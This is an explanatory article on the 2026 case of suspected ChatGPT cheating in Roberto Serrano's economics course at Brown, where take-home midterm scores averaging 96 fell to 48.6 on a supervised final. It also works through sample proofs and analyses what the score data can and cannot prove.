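# The 2026 AI cheating case in Roberto Serrano's economics course at Brown University

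## The course, the shooting and the decision to allow take-home exams

In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, let students in one of his courses take their midterm exam at home because a mass shooting on campus the previous December had left some of them afraid of classrooms. The 86 students averaged 96 out of 100. Serrano suspected that most of them had got answers from ChatGPT, and he moved the final exam into a supervised room. The 59 students who took the final averaged 48.6. According to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating* (2026), 53 of the 86 later admitted to using AI.

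Serrano is a game theorist, which means he uses mathematics to study situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. He comes from Madrid, where he took his first degree at the Universidad Complutense. After a doctorate at Harvard, he went to Brown, where he has spent 34 years. *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* (Pascual, 2026), in the Spanish newspaper El País, describes Serrano, who is 61, as one of the leading proponents of using game theory to analyse markets. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026), in Fortune, adds that he holds a named chair at Brown, is an editor of the field's leading journal, *Games and Economic Behavior*, and wrote two widely used textbooks, one of which his own department teaches from.

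Serrano is also blind. Gioino writes that he went blind at 17, while the Washington Post reporter Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, writes that he began to lose his sight at that age. He considered giving up his education but instead learned Braille and how to use a cane. At college he could not read back the notes he scrawled in class, so his father helped him reconstruct them and he copied them out in Braille. Serrano told Svrluga that plenty of people face worse, but that the experience convinced him that nobody learns without effort.

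The course was ECON 1170, "Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory", an advanced class for undergraduates. Welfare economics is the study of how well markets and policies serve people's well-being, and of when markets fail to do so. Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision, as in an election. In one well-known puzzle from social choice theory, there are three voters and three options, and one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so majority voting picks no winner. Results of this kind need proofs, and students who reviewed an earlier run of the course warned newcomers to be comfortable with proofs from calculus and linear algebra before they started. They reported working four to nine hours a week on ten problem sets, in addition to a midterm and a final. Answers on such an exam are mostly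 chains of reasoning, and there is often more than one sound way to build them.

### Take-home exams at Brown before 2026

In a take-home, closed-book exam, students work wherever they like, with ample time and no supervision, but may not use anything that would be banned in an exam hall. Professors liked the format because the extra time let them ask harder questions. A proof that few students would find in a timed sitting may be within reach of someone who has time to try one approach, drop it and start again. Serrano told Gioino that the "beauty" of take-home exams used to be that they let a professor push a class to a higher level.

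Serrano's students signed an integrity pledge when they took the midterm, Svrluga reports. Students who sign the pledge for a closed-book take-home exam promise to answer it without notes, other people or software. A faculty-led committee hears allegations that someone has broken the Academic Code, Brown's rules on honest work, but during the exam the promise is the only safeguard. Closed-book questions measure what the professor intended only if students keep that promise, whereas open-book exams allow students to look things up and the professor can write the questions with that in mind.

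Many Brown courses had adopted unsupervised exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. In an October 2024 article in the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald, *AI-assisted cheating pushes some professors to return to in-person exams*, instructors of three courses explained why they had since returned to in-person paper exams.

One of them, the genetics teacher Mark Johnson, had reasons that had little to do with AI. He had gone fully remote in the pandemic and found online exams flexible, and more accessible for some students. But students had to find a quiet place and working technology, and it was never quite clear which resources they could use. In a paper exam, everyone had a pencil and the exam sheet. Johnson thought ChatGPT would have been a bigger worry in a course built on memorised facts, whereas his exams required students to apply ideas to problems.

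Katherine Mason, an anthropologist whose course had essay midterms, named ChatGPT as a major reason she returned to blue books, the paper booklets in which American students traditionally write exams. She spoke of the temptation an online exam would create rather than of cheating she had caught.

The third instructor, the applied mathematician Amalia Culiuc, had grown tired of suspected collaboration and suspected use of AI in her statistics course. Groups of friends would hand in the same answer and explain that they had studied together, which she could not disprove. She saw the use of AI most clearly in a course on operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation), where students had to write proofs. Some of the text did not sound human, and she had found the phrase "as an AI language model" in students' work. She still let obvious cases go because she lacked evidence that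 would stand up in a formal complaint.

Culiuc also thought that students learned more once exams were in person again. She was using the same operations research notes as in autumn 2023, when the course had take-home exams, and students were now finding errors that nobody had noticed then. She was giving no fewer A grades than before. This is one lecturer's impression of two different groups of students, so it is weak evidence, but her course evaluations were consistent with it. Quite a few students wrote that take-home exams had made them engage less with the material, and some wrote that they had watched classmates cheat but hadn't felt able to report it.

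The trouble with unsupervised exams in a proof-based course was on public record at Brown more than a year before Serrano chose that format for ECON 1170. He had not been part of the earlier return to in-person exams because his course normally had them already. He switched to unsupervised exams for a quite different reason.

### The shooting of December 13, 2025

On December 13, 2025, before the autumn term's final exams were over, a gunman opened fire in a classroom at Brown, killing two students and wounding nine other people.

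One of the dead was Ella Cook. A few days earlier she had sat in Serrano's office and asked him to be her academic adviser. He described her to Gioino as "full of energy, full of ideas", and he learned of her death when he saw the names of the two victims. Two of his students were among the nine wounded. Both fought for their lives for weeks, and both survived. (Gioino's opening lines run these facts together, so that Cook seems to be one of two students of his who were shot; the fuller account further down concerns three people.)

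The day after the shooting, Francis J. Doyle III, the provost in charge of Brown's academic affairs, announced in *Update on Remaining Fall 2025 Classes and Exams* (Doyle, 2025) that no remaining class, exam, paper or project would go ahead as scheduled. In a second letter that day, he cancelled all remaining in-person exams that term, except at the medical school and in one executive business programme (Brown University, 2025).

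Students then had three ways to finish each course. They could accept a grade based on the work they had submitted before December 13. They could switch retroactively to a grade of satisfactory or no credit, with a transcript note about extenuating circumstances. Or, if the instructor had already assigned a final paper, project or take-home exam, they could submit it by January 7. For most of the university, the only final assessments left that term were unsupervised.

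### Serrano's plan for the spring

Doyle's two letters covered only the autumn term. Serrano himself seems to have chosen the exam format for spring 2026. The Korea Daily attributes the choice to a recommendation by Brown for remote testing, but Gioino and Svrluga both describe it as the professor's decision. So does the earliest of these reports, The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026), published in April.

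Serrano explained the decision most fully to Inside Higher Ed, an American news site about universities, in an interview that Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026) reproduces in part. He said that quite a few students had told him they were anxious about being in a classroom, and that he thought it "appropriate" to let them take their exams at home. Gioino similarly writes that some students were still too traumatised to set foot in a classroom, and that Serrano wanted to spare them the stress of sitting an exam in one.

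Inside Higher Ed called the exam Serrano's first take-home midterm in the nearly two decades he had taught the course, while Gioino writes that he had never chosen to give one in his whole career at Brown. By either account, he had no earlier take-home results from ECON 1170 to compare with the new ones.

Svrluga reports that Serrano made clear in the syllabus that both the midterm and the final would be take-home exams, so students choosing courses could know that ECON 1170 would have no supervised exam. Eighty-six students signed up. Pascual, quoted in Pharyngula's *No! You're saying students cheat?* (2026), reports that Serrano had never had more than 30 students in the course at a time and sometimes had only eight. Svrluga's "about triple the typical enrollment" is, if anything, an understatement, since 86 is nearly three times the course's previous maximum.

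The jump in enrolment surprised Serrano. In the Inside Higher Ed interview he attributed it to the promise of take-home exams, but with Svrluga he only wondered whether that was the cause. The explanation is an inference from timing, but a fairly good one. His reputation as a teacher can hardly account for a sudden jump, because students had given him very high ratings for years while the class stayed small. The timing doesn't show who the extra students were. Some may have feared exam rooms, some may have wanted an easier route through a hard subject, and some may have planned from the start to use a chatbot. This mixture could also have made the class weaker than earlier ones, so the jump in enrolment is a rival explanation for part of what the scores later showed.

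By then, a chatbot could do much of what the exam required. Svrluga recalls that when ChatGPT came out in 2022, some educators doubted that such systems could solve difficult mathematical problems, and adds, "Now they can." The nearest dated evidence for undergraduate proofs comes from Serrano's test of ChatGPT on his midterm, which The Brown Daily Herald reported in April 2026. For a question with a very simple proof, ChatGPT produced a valid but needlessly convoluted one.

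## March and April 2026: the take-home midterm and the signs of AI use

The 86 students in ECON 1170 took the midterm on March 5, 2026. (Pascual once gives the number as 89, but he also reports that 59 students took the final and 27 did not, which adds up to 86.) Serrano meant the exam to take two hours, but it was open for eleven, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026), a statistical study of the case that draws partly on an essay by Serrano.

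Serrano took the chance to ask harder questions than usual. He told Pascual that he had changed some assumptions in models from class and asked students to show whether statements were true or false under the new ones. Such questions are hard to answer from memory because a student who has learned a theorem and its proof still has to work out which steps relied on the old assumption, then either repair the proof or find a counterexample, a single case in which the statement fails.

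The voting puzzle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A is an illustration, though not one of Serrano's questions. Suppose the three options lie on a line, with B in the middle, and each voter has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. A lecturer can prove in class that three such voters never produce this cycle. An exam question might then ask whether this is still true if one voter breaks the rule. The cycle can then occur, for example when the first voter ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The first two voters follow the rule, but the third breaks it by putting the middle option last.

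### The scores

The midterm average was 96 out of 100 and the median was 98. Of the 86 students, 40 had perfect scores, so the other 46 lost an average of seven or eight points each. Serrano said the averages on earlier midterms were much lower, from 65 to 80 according to most reports, including Gioino's, or from 65 to 85 according to The Brown Daily Herald.

The count of 40 may be a round number. Topaz and Bahl found 23 perfect midterms in the published scores of the 59 students who later took the final. Serrano has said that 22 of the other 27 students also scored 100, which would make the total 45.

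Serrano told the Chronicle of Higher Education that he knew at once that something was "fishy", according to The College Fix's *Brown University professor bans take-home exams after mass cheating*. He told The Brown Daily Herald that the score distribution was "absolutely ridiculous", especially for an exam he had deliberately made harder. The long window would have helped an honest class too, so he could not tell from the scores alone how students had got their answers, and he and his graders had to look at what the students had written.

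### The shared proof by contradiction

Pascual writes that the graders had already warned Serrano about irregularities in the exams. Some answers contained unusual passages, and ChatGPT produced similar ones when given the questions.

The students' answers matched ChatGPT's most clearly on a question that, Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald, had a "very simple, direct proof". ChatGPT and many of the students instead used proof by contradiction, which means assuming that the statement is false and showing that something impossible follows. Nobody has published an exact count, but Svrluga writes of "numerous" students and Gioino of dozens of exams. In the Inside Higher Ed interview excerpted by Why Evolution Is True, Serrano described ChatGPT's answers as "kind of correct, but very off". He called the contradiction argument "very contrived" and said he could tell that no human had written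 it.

Proof by contradiction is a valid method, and for some results it is the natural one. For example, the usual proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction begins by supposing that it is one. Serrano was struck by the method's use on his question, which did not need it.

Serrano's question is not public, so here is a made-up example from the same branch of economics. Take a society of *n* people and two options, *x* and *y*. Each person *i* gets a utility from each option, written uᵢ(x) and uᵢ(y), which is a number for how well off the option makes that person. The example needs three definitions:

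- Option *x* *Pareto dominates* option *y* if nobody is worse off under *x* and at least one person is better off. In symbols, uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every person *i*, and uⱼ(x) > uⱼ(y) for at least one person *j*.
- A *social welfare function* W turns any list of *n* utilities, one per person, into a single number. Society ranks *x* above *y* if the list for *x* gets the higher number.
- W is *increasing in everyone's utility* if its value goes up whenever one person's utility goes up and everyone else's stays the same.

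The statement to prove is that if W is increasing in everyone's utility and *x* Pareto dominates *y*, then W ranks *x* above *y*.

A direct proof takes a few lines. Start with the list of utilities under *y*, and go through the people one at a time, replacing each person's utility with the one they get under *x*. If the two utilities are equal, W stays where it was. If the new one is higher, W goes up. The new one is never lower, and for at least one person it is higher. At the end the list is the one for *x*, and W has gone up at least once and never down, so W ranks *x* above *y*. With three people whose utilities are (3, 5, 2) under *y* and (4, 5, 6) under *x*, the steps are:

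W(3, 5, 2) < W(4, 5, 2) = W(4, 5, 2) < W(4, 5, 6)

We can also prove the same result by a needless contradiction. Suppose that *x* Pareto dominates *y* but W does *not* rank *x* above *y*. For each *k* from 0 to *n*, let zₖ be the list of utilities in which the first *k* people have their utilities from *x* and everyone else has theirs from *y*. Then z₀ is the list under *y* and zₙ is the list under *x*, so by our supposition W(zₙ) ≤ W(z₀). Either W falls at some step or it never falls. If it never falls, it never rises either, because a rise would make it end above where it began, so all the values from W(z₀) to W(zₙ) are equal.

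- Suppose W falls between zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. Only person *k*'s utility changed at that step, so it must have gone down, since otherwise W would have stayed the same or gone up. But nobody is worse off under *x*, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose all the values are equal. Pick a person *j* who is better off under *x*. Only this person's utility changed between zⱼ₋₁ and zⱼ, and it went up, so W(zⱼ) > W(zⱼ₋₁). But the two values are equal, which is again a contradiction.

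Neither case is possible, so the supposition is false, and W ranks *x* above *y*.

Both proofs are valid, and both rest on the same point, that W goes up when one person gains and nobody loses. The longer one adds a supposition, extra notation and a split into cases, which the argument doesn't need. A student who has seen the idea of changing one utility at a time has little reason to include them.

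It would not be suspicious for most of a class to write the obvious proof, but many students giving the same unnecessarily indirect proof may have had a common source. ChatGPT was an obvious candidate, since it had produced the same argument, although a single student's answer passed around the class would have had a similar effect.

### The identical scripts

Serrano also noticed that students who often study together had handed in exams he described to The Brown Daily Herald as "absolutely identical", and that they had lost points on the same questions. Two good students can easily arrive at the same correct answer, but they are much less likely to make all the same mistakes.

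These scripts are evidence of collaboration, but not necessarily of AI use. Friends could have worked through the exam together, or one could have copied from another, without using a chatbot. Students who had each put the questions to ChatGPT separately would probably have produced less similar papers, because its wording, and sometimes its argument, changes from one request to the next. One student may also have got answers from ChatGPT and shared them, which would involve both kinds of cheating.

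Amalia Culiuc's statistics students had said their answers matched because they studied together. Studying together before an exam is legitimate and can leave two people with the same misconception, but it is harder to see how it could produce two identical scripts. If the students worked together during the exam, they broke the pledge whether or not they used AI.

In March, Serrano had strange scores and some suspicious scripts, and he had to decide how to handle a class in which some students had presumably done the work themselves. He eventually concluded that at least 50 of the 86 students had cheated, a figure Pascual reported in June.

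### The offer to the class

Serrano told the class that there seemed to have been widespread cheating and that the final would be in person. He did not void the midterm or fail anyone over it, but made the students an offer. Slashdot's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI To Cheat* (2026) reproduces his written version from Inside Higher Ed. He would "give the class a chance to prove me wrong". If scores on the final were distributed roughly as they were on the midterm, the midterm would count. Otherwise he would void it and give the final more weight, "which is of course what I expect to happen".

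The final was originally worth 50% of the course grade, and Topaz and Bahl report that it would rise to 80% if Serrano voided the midterm, so the midterm was apparently worth 30%. The remaining 20% was probably homework, since Serrano told Pascual that weekly exercises would stop counting the following year. Pascual and Gioino both write that only the final would count if the midterm were voided, which is slightly too strong.

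A three-hour closed-book exam replaced the promised take-home final for everyone, including the students who were afraid of classrooms.

Only an exceptionally strong class could have kept its midterm scores under this offer, and Serrano made it plain that he did not think he had one. An honest but ordinary class would probably have averaged between 65 and 80 on the final, the normal range for the course's midterms, and lost its midterm scores because that is far below 96. The condition also applied to the class as a whole, so a student who had honestly earned a 95 on the midterm could not save that score by getting another 95 on the final.

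Serrano did not have to decide which students had cheated, because everyone would take the same supervised exam. Those who had relied on ChatGPT had until May to learn the material or leave the course.

When reporters asked how the students had reacted, Serrano said there was silence. He told Gioino that he thought most of the cheaters weren't in class that day. He may be right, but the silence is weak evidence either way, because honest students may not want to speak up either when their professor has just told the whole class that he suspects mass cheating.

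Reports differ on when Serrano made his angriest remarks. In Gioino's account, he returned to class after grading the midterm and said that students who just press a button and let an AI do the work show themselves to be "completely irrelevant". He asked why they were at a university if they refused to learn, and whether they thought they needed a Brown degree for that. He ended by reminding them of the honour pledge: "You all signed this, right? Sadly, that's the value of your signature." Svrluga also describes an announcement after the midterm, met with silence, but she places his question "Why are you here?" after the final, when he told the class that he was voiding the midterm.

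Gioino's order seems more likely for a classroom speech, since a course does not normally meet after its final. But Serrano may well have asked his students the question twice, the second time in writing.

### What colleagues and students said in April

The Brown Daily Herald reported on the midterm in April, before the results of the final were known. By then Serrano had decided to return to in-person exams in all his courses. Several other economists at Brown told the newspaper they had seen signs of AI use in their own courses, mostly in homework.

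Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, an assistant professor, said that students had suddenly become much better at homework, with "perfect performance" there but "poor performance" on tests. He had made homework count for less of the course grade so that students would gain less by handing in a chatbot's answers. After hearing about Serrano's class, he had no plans to give take-home exams in the foreseeable future, and he did not see how any colleague could trust one. Rajiv Vohra, another economics professor, thought AI might be a problem for homework and take-home exams but did not appear to be one for in-person exams.

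Sylvia Kuo, a teaching professor, suspected AI use even though she grades homework on effort rather than correctness. She had seen "weird answers" that reached a solution but used terms that did not match what students had learned in class. If a chatbot wrote those answers, the students were presumably trying to save time rather than gain points, so lowering the weight of homework might not do much to stop them.

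Exam scores in Kuo's course had also fallen over the past year, although the content of the exams had stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. She took this as a sign that students were no longer using their "own brain" to learn. Her exams allowed a better comparison than Serrano's, because his format was new and his class was a very different size. But a weaker group of students could have caused the same drop, and Kuo inferred the role of AI from the scores and the unusual homework.

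Kuo said that the students in formal cheating cases had usually not studied and were "panicking like crazy". Love Wallace, the associate dean who reviews all allegations under the Academic Code, wrote that violations were almost never malicious. She thought students generally made a split-second decision under immense pressure. That description fits a student who glances at a neighbour's paper better than one with eleven hours to finish a two-hour exam at home, although students who put off the exam until the last hour may have panicked too.

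The three students the newspaper quoted were talking about cheating in general, and two of them about economics courses in particular. Liam Fitzgerald, a business economics student, thought many people cheat because they have a lot going on and don't believe they can learn the material in the time they have put in. Genie Dickens, a student of biology and economics, partly blamed practice exams. She said some students store formulas in a calculator or write them on a note because they know what will be on the test. Neither method requires AI, and the first works in a supervised room if nobody checks the calculators.

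Irene Zheng, who was studying applied mathematics and economics, thought that the pressure of grading on a curve made students more likely to cheat. In many economics courses, a fixed share of the class, perhaps 30 or 40%, gets an A. Every student who cheats into that group pushes someone else out, so students who believe their classmates are cheating have a reason to cheat as well.

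## May 2026: the in-person final and the chart of both scores

In May 2026, 59 students took the three-hour final in a supervised room. They averaged 48.6 out of 100, and the average had never before dropped below 65. Serrano called the result by far a historic low in his Inside Higher Ed interview, which the blog beSpacific excerpts in *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI to Cheat*.

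Three students scored zero, and 19 failed. Sag writes in *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, an open letter to fellow law professors at Emory University, that the 19 failed even after Serrano had lowered the passing mark. Gioino reports that the 19 were among the 59 students who took the exam. If so, 40 of the 86 students who had taken the midterm went on to pass.

The three zeros did little to lower the average. The other 56 students averaged about 51, still some 14 points below the previous lowest average. Most students could do some of the exam but not enough of it, and at most three can have handed in blank papers, since a blank paper scores zero.

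The highest score was 95, earned by a student who had also scored 95 on the midterm, so it was possible to do nearly the whole exam in three hours. One excellent score is little evidence of whether the exam was harder than those of earlier years. Serrano told Svrluga that the class still had a very strong group of students who showed a good command of difficult material.

Gioino, Svrluga and Pascual, who all interviewed Serrano, say that the final was in person but not whether students wrote it by hand. Students may have done so, as they did in the Brown courses that had gone back to blue books.

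### The 27 students who left

After Serrano announced the change of format, 18 students dropped the course. Another nine stayed enrolled but did not take the final. Serrano told Pascual that 22 of these 27 students had scored 100 on the midterm.

Students with perfect midterm scores left far more often than their classmates. If there were 45 of them, about half left, compared with five of the other 41 students. If the usual count of 40 is right, the difference is slightly larger.

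Students who scored 100 on the midterm were about four times as likely to leave. Some students probably left because they were afraid of classrooms, but that fear has no obvious connection with a perfect midterm, so it does not explain the difference.

If the scores were genuine, doubts about the material do not explain the departures either. A student who had honestly earned 100 on an unusually hard exam had less to fear from a supervised one than a classmate with 85, but a student who had copied the answers from ChatGPT had good reason to fear it. A few honest students may have left because they resented the accusation, but many would have had to do so to account for 22 departures.

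This is some of the more telling evidence in the case, but it is indirect. Gioino, Pascual and Svrluga quote none of the 27, and Serrano's figure of 22 does not separate those who dropped the course from those who missed the exam. The two groups may have had different reasons. Students who dropped the course avoided a grade, whereas the nine who stayed enrolled missed an exam worth at least half their grade. Those nine may have decided too late to drop the course, fallen ill or given up.

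The departures cannot explain the record low, however. If all 27 students had taken the final and scored 100, the average for the full class of 86 would have been 64.7, still just under the lowest average Serrano had seen before.

### How the voided midterm changed the grades

Serrano had promised to count the midterm if scores on the final had roughly the same distribution. They clearly did not, so he told the class he was voiding the midterm. According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, the final then counted for 80% of the course grade, up from 50%.

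We can work out what this did to each student. Let *M* be the student's midterm score, *F* the score on the final and *H* the score on the remaining 20% of the course, which was probably homework. The course total was originally going to be

0.3*M* + 0.5*F* + 0.2*H*

and after Serrano voided the midterm it was

0.8*F* + 0.2*H*

Subtracting the first total from the second leaves 0.3(*F* − *M*). Each student's total therefore changed by three tenths of the gap between their two exam scores:

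- The student with 95 on both exams lost nothing.
- A student with 100 on the midterm and 48.6 on the final, the class average, lost about 15 points out of 100.
- A student with 100 on the midterm and zero on the final lost 30 points.
- Anyone who did better on the final than on the midterm gained.

The rule took no account of why a student's score had fallen. A student who honestly earned 90 on the eleven-hour midterm and then 70 on the three-hour final would have lost six points. The loss would have been the same for someone who copied a perfect midterm from ChatGPT, got scared by the announcement, and studied hard enough to score 80 on the final. The cheater would have lost the benefit of cheating but received no further punishment.

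The new weights also made the course grade depend heavily on one exam session. That would disadvantage any student who was ill that day, or who found it hard to think in an exam room five months after the shooting. But keeping the midterm would have given up to 30 points to students who had perhaps done none of the work.

### How to read the chart

On July 8, Inside Higher Ed published a chart of both sets of scores. The reporter Emma Whitford made the chart, according to FlowingData, a data visualisation site. The scores came from Serrano, and excerpts in Why Evolution Is True show that he had sent the same data to Brown's Academic Code committee in May.

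The chart has 59 rows, one for each student who took both exams, with labels S1 to S59 in place of names. In each row, an orange dot marks the midterm score and a grey dot marks the score on the final.

The chart shows how individual scores changed as the class average fell from the nineties to 48.6, which the two averages alone can't show. It looks much more like nearly everyone lost about half of their marks than like half of the students kept scores of about 97 while the other half dropped to zero. The latter pattern would have split the class into two distinct groups, and it would have been tempting to call one honest and the other dishonest.

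#### The top rows

The rows seem to run from the highest score on the final to the lowest, with the zeros at the bottom. S1 would then be the student who scored 95 twice, whose two dots overlap. FlowingData wrote that student number one "may carry on" but everybody else needs to learn to think for themselves.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*, only two of the 59 students scored within 10% of their midterm result on the final, and only one of those two improved. Most of the "very strong group" that Serrano praised must therefore have dropped by more than a tenth. He evidently did not regard every drop of that size as a sign that a student had learned nothing, and it need not be one, since good students can lose marks when they have three hours instead of eleven.

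#### The middle rows

Sag observes that most of the class scored near the top of the scale on the midterm and 30 to 50 points lower on the final. That puts a typical final score (grey dot) between about 45 and 70. The midterm scores (orange dots) are much closer together, with nearly all of them between 85 and 100, according to The Decoder.

The average drop can also be estimated without the chart. All 86 students averaged 96 on the midterm, so the 59 who stayed must have averaged at least 94, even if all 27 who left had scored 100. The 59 averaged 48.6 on the final, so their average fell by at least 45 points.

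The midterm scores, shown as orange dots, are so close together that they give little idea of how each student did on the final. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes Why Evolution Is True, saw no apparent correlation between the two scores and noted that many students who did terribly on the final had nearly perfect midterms. Because 23 of the 59 students tied for the top midterm score, the exam could do little to rank them, however they got their answers.

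Two rows further down the chart look different from those around them. On the day the chart came out, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan posted it with "props to students 1, 22, and 31", and Sag picks out the same three. Tom's Hardware counts only two students whose scores were close, which does not necessarily contradict them. Nyhan and Sag were judging by eye, and Sag calls the three pairs of scores only "moderately close". A 10% limit is also stricter for students with low midterm scores, since it allows a change of 9.5 points from a score of 95 but only six from a score of 60.

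Sag points out that S22 would have had the worst midterm score in the class if the midterm had counted. But if the rows follow the order of the final, S22 came 22nd out of 59 on that exam. S22 is also probably the student in the Tom's Hardware pair who improved, because S1 scored the same both times, and S31 scored at least as high as S22 on the midterm and no higher on the final.

Sag treats S22 as an example of an honest student harmed by other people's cheating. S22's low score on the unsupervised midterm does not prove that the student kept the pledge, but it is hard to see what S22 could have gained by breaking it. Judged on the midterm alone, S22 would have looked like the weakest student in the class, despite scoring above average on the supervised final. Voiding the midterm corrected this and probably helped S22 slightly.

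#### The bottom rows

According to The Decoder's description of the chart, the students in the last three rows, S57 to S59, scored 100 on the midterm and zero on the final, the widest gap possible.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for a drop that large over about two months in the same course. A student might have panicked, or looked at the questions and decided there was no point in trying. Panic is more plausible here than in most courses because of the shooting. It could explain one or two zeros, but it is much less likely to explain why nearly all the other students' scores fell as well.

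#### The missing rows

The chart leaves out the 27 students who took the midterm but not the final, since they have no second score to plot. If Whitford had included their midterm scores, the chart would have 22 more orange dots at 100.

Nyhan pointed out that the chart shows the class after these students had "bailed", and concluded that the reality was even worse. He is probably right, given how many of them had perfect midterms and chose not to be tested again, but how they would have scored on the final is unknown. The chart covers 59 of the 86 students, and the missing 27 were not a random sample, so it can't reliably show what share of the whole class did badly.

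The chart also includes no earlier class for comparison. Some gap between a midterm and a final is normal, but judging by the averages of earlier years, a typical class cannot have dropped by anywhere near 45 points.

### Where the reports disagree

The reports differ on several figures, mostly because reporters shortened or combined what Serrano had told them. In the clearest case, Gioino and Svrluga write that 27 students dropped the course, while Inside Higher Ed separates the 18 who dropped it from the nine who missed the exam. *Suspecting AI cheating, Ivy League prof ordered an in-person final* (Greenhalgh, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica article that adds the 18 and the nine and cites El País for the 22 perfect scores among those 27.

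All the figures come from Serrano, so agreement between two outlets is not independent confirmation. The table therefore uses the more precise figure, or the one that fits best with the others.

| Point | What the reports give | Better supported |
|---|---|---|
| Students who left | 27 dropped the course (Gioino, Svrluga); 18 dropped it and nine missed the final (Inside Higher Ed, in beSpacific) | 18 and nine. They add up to 27, and Pascual writes only that 27 "did not show up". |
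| Students who took the midterm | 86 (The Brown Daily Herald, Gioino); 89 (Pascual) | 86. The student newspaper had this figure in April, and Pascual's own 59 and 27 add up to it. |
| Average on the final | 48 (Gioino, Pascual); 48.6 (Svrluga, The Decoder) | 48.6. The lower figure seems to be the same number without its decimal. |
| Weight of the final | 50% (Pascual); 80% (The Decoder) | Both. It was 50% in the original plan and 80% once Serrano had voided the midterm. |
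| Students with similar scores on both exams | Two (Tom's Hardware); three (Sag) | Two, if "similar" means within 10%. Sag's three come from a looser reading of the chart. |

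## What the two sets of scores can and cannot prove

Serrano told Svrluga that it was "basically impossible" to explain the data without massive cheating. He is very probably right if the data include the odd proof, the matching scripts and the 22 perfect midterms among the 27 students who left. The scores alone support a weaker conclusion, because several innocent causes could each explain part of the gap between March and May.

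### The comparison with earlier classes

Most reports compare the 2026 averages with those of earlier years, when midterms averaged 65 to 80 and finals never averaged less than 65. A selection effect distorts this comparison, because the classes attracted different students. Serrano's earlier classes had at most 30 students, who had signed up for a hard course with supervised exams. The 86 students in 2026 had signed up for a course that promised to have no supervised exams. They might well have been weaker at proofs than the earlier students, even if none of them cheated.

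A weaker class could fully explain the record low in May. Suppose that 30 of the 59 students who took the final were the kind who had always taken the course, and that they averaged 65. For the class to average 48.6, the other 29 must have averaged about 32. That is low but believable for people who chose a difficult subject because of its exam format.

The midterm scores don't fit this explanation. Weak students should have scored below the usual 65 to 80, especially since Serrano had made the exam harder than usual, but the class averaged 96. Assuming that the newcomers were even weaker would help explain the May scores, but it would make the March scores harder to explain.

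### The same 59 students on two exams

The selection effect disappears if we look only at the 59 students who took both exams. Their average fell by at least 45 points, from about 94 to 48.6. Without the three zeros on the final, the fall is still about 43 points.

Sag calls the case a "natural experiment", meaning that events produced a comparison a researcher might have set up on purpose. The comparison is rather messy, though. A researcher measuring the effect of supervision would have changed only the supervision, but Serrano's final also had different questions, a shorter time limit and presumably more material.

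The earlier averages are still useful here, because they give a rough idea of how far an ordinary class might fall between the two exams. Taking the highest midterm average Serrano gave most reporters (80) and the lowest final average (65), an earlier class could have fallen by 15 points at most. The 2026 fall then splits into three parts:

- about 14 points, from 94 down to 80, by which the 59 students beat the best earlier midterm average
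- 15 points, from 80 down to 65, which an earlier class might also have lost
- about 16 points, from 65 down to 48.6, by which they missed the worst earlier final average

Using 85, the upper limit Serrano gave The Brown Daily Herald, the parts are about 9, 20 and 16 points. Either way, at least 25 of the 45 points need an explanation specific to 2026.

#### More material and less time

A final usually covers more than a midterm, and students are tired by the end of term. But this was presumably true in earlier years too, so the extra material helps explain the middle part of the drop in scores and little or nothing of the other two parts.

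Time explains the first part much better. Students had eleven hours for an exam that Serrano meant to take two. Sag, writing about law exams, notes that extra time tends to raise everyone's scores and that the size of the gain depends on the exam. The gain could be large in a proof course. A gain of fourteen points doesn't seem impossible, although the harder questions would have lowered scores.

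Extra time in March doesn't explain the third part. Earlier classes averaged 65 or more on finals that were also supervised, and they were under the same pressure if the time limit was similar.

#### A harder final

Serrano had told the class that he expected the scores to collapse, then set the exam that would test that prediction. This matters even if he acted fairly, because it is hard to write two exams of equal difficulty even without a stake in the result. Nobody has published the final's questions or compared them with those of earlier years.

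Serrano's lower passing mark is only weak evidence that the exam was hard. According to TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*, he normally passed everyone who scored at least 50, but lowered the mark to 40 this time. Teachers do this when an exam turns out harder than they intended, but also when they don't want to fail half the class.

A harder final can't have lowered every student's score by 16 points, because the student who scored 95 would then have earned 111 on a normal one. But a hard exam usually hurts middling and weak students more than the best, so it could still have lowered the average considerably. This too would explain only the May result.

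#### Anxiety after the shooting

Fear of classrooms was new in 2026, and Serrano thought it serious enough to change the exam format. But fear alone could explain the missing 16 points only if it was both common and severe. If it affected only a third of the 59 students, each of them would have had to lose about 48 points. If it affected half, each would have had to lose about 33.

The most frightened students may have been among the 27 who never took the final. If so, their fear did not lower its average. According to The College Fix, Serrano told the Chronicle of Higher Education that "quite a few" students signed the exam and handed it in blank, but at most three can have done so. No one can tell from a blank exam whether the student was frightened or had never learned the material.

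#### Students who stopped studying

Students who expect a take-home final have less reason to practise proofs until they can write them from memory. Some may also have let ChatGPT do their homework, which would have left them unprepared in May even if they broke no rules during the midterm.

The dates make this less convincing. If students had neglected the course from the start, they should have done badly in March. If they stopped studying after March, they did so just when Serrano had told them that the final would be supervised and might count for 80% of the grade. Studying with AI also doesn't always lead to poor exam results. In a small comparison at UMass Amherst, an economics class that was encouraged to use AI, with guidance, did about as well on exams as one that was barred from using it.

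#### All the innocent causes together

No single explanation other than cheating accounts for both the unusually high midterm scores and the unusually low final scores, but a combination might. If the class was about as good as its predecessors, the extra time added at least 14 points to the midterm average, and a difficult exam and anxiety about the room together took 16 points off the final average, then the averages would come out about right without any cheating.

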